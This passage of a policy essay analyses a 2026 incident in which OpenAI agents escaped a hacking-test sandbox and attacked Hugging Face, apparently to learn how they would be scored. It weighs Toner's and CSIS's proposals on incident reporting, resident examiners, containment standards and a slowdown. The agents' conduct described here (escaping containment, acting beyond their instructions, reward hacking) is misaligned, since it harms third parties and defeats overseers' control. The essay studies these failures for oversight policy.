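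She thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. METR later judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would be scored. Either motive would be reward hacking, so the correction does not weaken her explanation.

Toner mainly argued that American policy was wrong to focus on the moment of public release. The White House had begun, in effect, to require tests before companies released their most advanced models to the public. But neither the unreleased OpenAI model nor the unguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public when the agents attacked. Toner called companies' internal use of such systems an "enormous blind spot". She added that the public knew about the attack only because both companies had volunteered the information, and that no current policy on frontier risks would have required them to tell even a government agency.

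That claim is correct or nearly correct. California requires developers to report a loss of control only when it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither. In Europe, Constantin reported doubts about whether the AI Act's duties cover the model OpenAI blamed.

As a first step, Toner wanted regular tests, perhaps quarterly, of the best models inside each company, using the tests that already apply before release. For the longer term, she suggested borrowing practices from other industries. Bank regulators place teams of "resident examiners" in the offices of major banks, biology laboratories must have stronger protections for more dangerous material, and several industries must report incidents so that others can learn from them.

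Quarterly tests are the weakest of these ideas as a response to the July attack. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so more tests would create more chances to escape unless companies first improved their sandboxes. The attack came about six weeks after the warning in late May, so both could have fallen between two quarterly tests.

Incident reporting would have suited this case better, if the rules covered escapes that had not yet hurt anyone. A duty to report within 15 days, California's limit for most serious incidents, would have alerted officials in mid-June. They could then have asked OpenAI to stop the evaluation, though they would have needed legal authority to require it. A resident examiner might have noticed sooner.

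Toner could also have connected the attack to her 2024 proposal for whistleblowers. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. The report appeared two months after Toner's essay, and it describes almost exactly the pressure she had told the Senate about. We can't know whether the employees would have gone to the government if the law had protected them. Saunders had told senators that protection was not enough, because employees also need to know which official to call.

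Toner gave several interviews in August. CSET's news pages list an August 10 Washington Post article on models that broke out of tests and an August 18 New York Times interview. CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026) describes the interview as covering AI systems that hack, deceive people and coordinate with one another, and whether companies can safely monitor and control them. The headline goes further than her essay, but newspapers usually write their own headlines, so this one is weak evidence of her view.

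### CSIS on containment

CSIS responded on August 24 with a commentary by Mehta and a two-hour event, *AI Agent Containment Failures*, held with LawAI, a legal research institute. A Hugging Face employee explained the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam gave the keynote speech, and Mehta moderated a panel with Toner, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI and Matt Pearl, who directs a CSIS program on strategic technologies. CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026) described the problem as security risks in developing, training and evaluating models.

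In June, Mehta and Williams had criticized Trump's executive order because they worried about cyberattacks, and writing on that subject usually focuses on people who misuse models. In July, nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so CSIS now had to discuss what an AI system might do without a person directing it.

In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) found deep flaws in the cybersecurity of frontier laboratories and in the rules that govern AI. A Mexican university's summary of his commentary (Observatorio Global UDLAP, *Out of Bounds*) ends with a call for enforceable standards for containing agents, mandatory reports when an agent breaks out of a test, and stronger evaluation requirements. All three would help with loss of control. A rule on reporting breakouts would have covered the late-May escape, which a rule triggered only by injuries would miss.

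CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, the podcast version of the panel, runs nearly an hour. Its timestamps show that the speakers spent about 12 minutes on the three topics that concerned incident reporting: the limits of present rules, compliance, and how to prevent abuse of a reporting system. They spent almost six minutes on two legal liability topics and less than four on competition between the United States and China, the subject on which both centers built their reputations.

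The listed topics do not include why the agents misbehaved or how developers could train them differently, although the speakers may have discussed these questions when they reviewed what they had learned since July. The word "containment" is useful for a sandbox that leaks, but less so for an agent that a company has installed and given access to its email, files and payments.

### Misconduct, weak security or missing rules

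Three failures contributed to the July attack. The agents did something nobody had asked for, the sandboxes did not contain them, and OpenAI carried on after the warning in May, as no American rule clearly forbade it from doing. Mehta and Toner both emphasized the missing rules, along with weak security in Mehta's case and the agents' conduct in Toner's. Both therefore thought that government should know more about what companies do before they release a model.

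Some critics reject the claim that the agents misbehaved. According to PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, considered the story of machines going rogue a distraction from the real problem. Marcus argued that the so-called rogue agents "actually do what they are programmed to do". OpenAI had told its models to hack and removed the guardrails, so it is partly responsible for what followed.

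This is a good argument against excusing OpenAI, but it does not show that the agents were under control. Instructions to hack a test system do not include permission to attack another company. Toner said developers had predicted this outcome, but that does not mean they intended it. If anything, a company that expects its agents to cheat has a stronger duty to build sandboxes that can contain them.

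Government standards and inspections for sandboxes would not be enough, because stronger models will be better at finding flaws in any sandbox and companies want to use agents outside them. If reward hacking is the deeper cause, officials also need to fund research on training agents that stay within their instructions. Toner's explanation is the better guide to what will go wrong next, but Mehta's remedies are more practical in the short run, because Toner herself wrote that nobody knows how to prevent such behavior.

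The US government has since moved some way toward both positions. On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices that define "control incidents" as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight without instruction from an operator or adversary. Eurasia Review notes that the guidance distinguishes these incidents from attacks that people direct. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had told NIST's testing center to concentrate on weapons and hacking. Legislators could use the new definition to write the reporting duty that the CSIS panel discussed, because the law would need to define the incidents companies must report.

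OpenAI has also taken a voluntary step that resembles Toner's resident examiners. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the attempt. Apollo will publish its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to cut a conclusion merely because it is unfavorable.

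This arrangement addresses loss of control more directly than any of the laws in the table. But OpenAI chose these assessors and agreed to a short pilot, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator and can return year after year. Zvi points out that the arrangement also falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

### Calls to slow development

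The attack increased support for slowing AI development. One sign was "Pacing the Frontier", the letter on automated AI research from employees of frontier companies. In September Amodei called for a global slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive government response in their article *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. When a reporter asked President Trump whether he worried that AI could lead to human extinction, he said he did not, and that his concern was that the United States would be in a very bad position if it didn't "win AI".

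CSIS put the letter on the reading list for its August panel, along with an OpenAI post on pacing the development of models with dangerous hacking skills. The panel also spent about two and a half minutes on how employees of AI companies act as regulators in practice. That description fits the summer, when staff had raised alarms that no one was legally required to hear. Searches found no publication by either center that supports or opposes the letter or a slowdown.

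Toner had reported the same wish in 2024. According to Hendrix, she told Hawley that people at several companies had said, in effect, "please help us slow down" and had asked for rules that would protect them from market pressure. She did not propose a slowdown herself, and her answer to the objection about China does not easily apply to one. In her 2024 testimony, she argued that light regulation need not slow innovation at all and that China was far from being poised to overtake the United States. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, which made the claim about China harder to defend. A deliberate slowdown would give up part of the American lead, so its supporters have to explain why the added safety is worth the loss.

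A government can prepare to slow AI development without committing to slow it now. It could learn to monitor large training runs and automated research, agree with other countries on how to check one another, and then decide not to use those powers. Such preparation is close to the stronger oversight that Toner wanted Congress to prepare in 2024, and it would have been a natural proposal for either center to develop after July.

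Neither center has said what evidence should make a company stop work or allow it to start again. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause in September, and no outside body has the authority to decide when it may resume. An if-then rule could set these conditions in advance, for example by requiring a developer whose agents escaped a sandbox to suspend similar tests until an independent assessor confirmed that the flaw was fixed and the monitoring worked. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to stop its hacking evaluation in late May.
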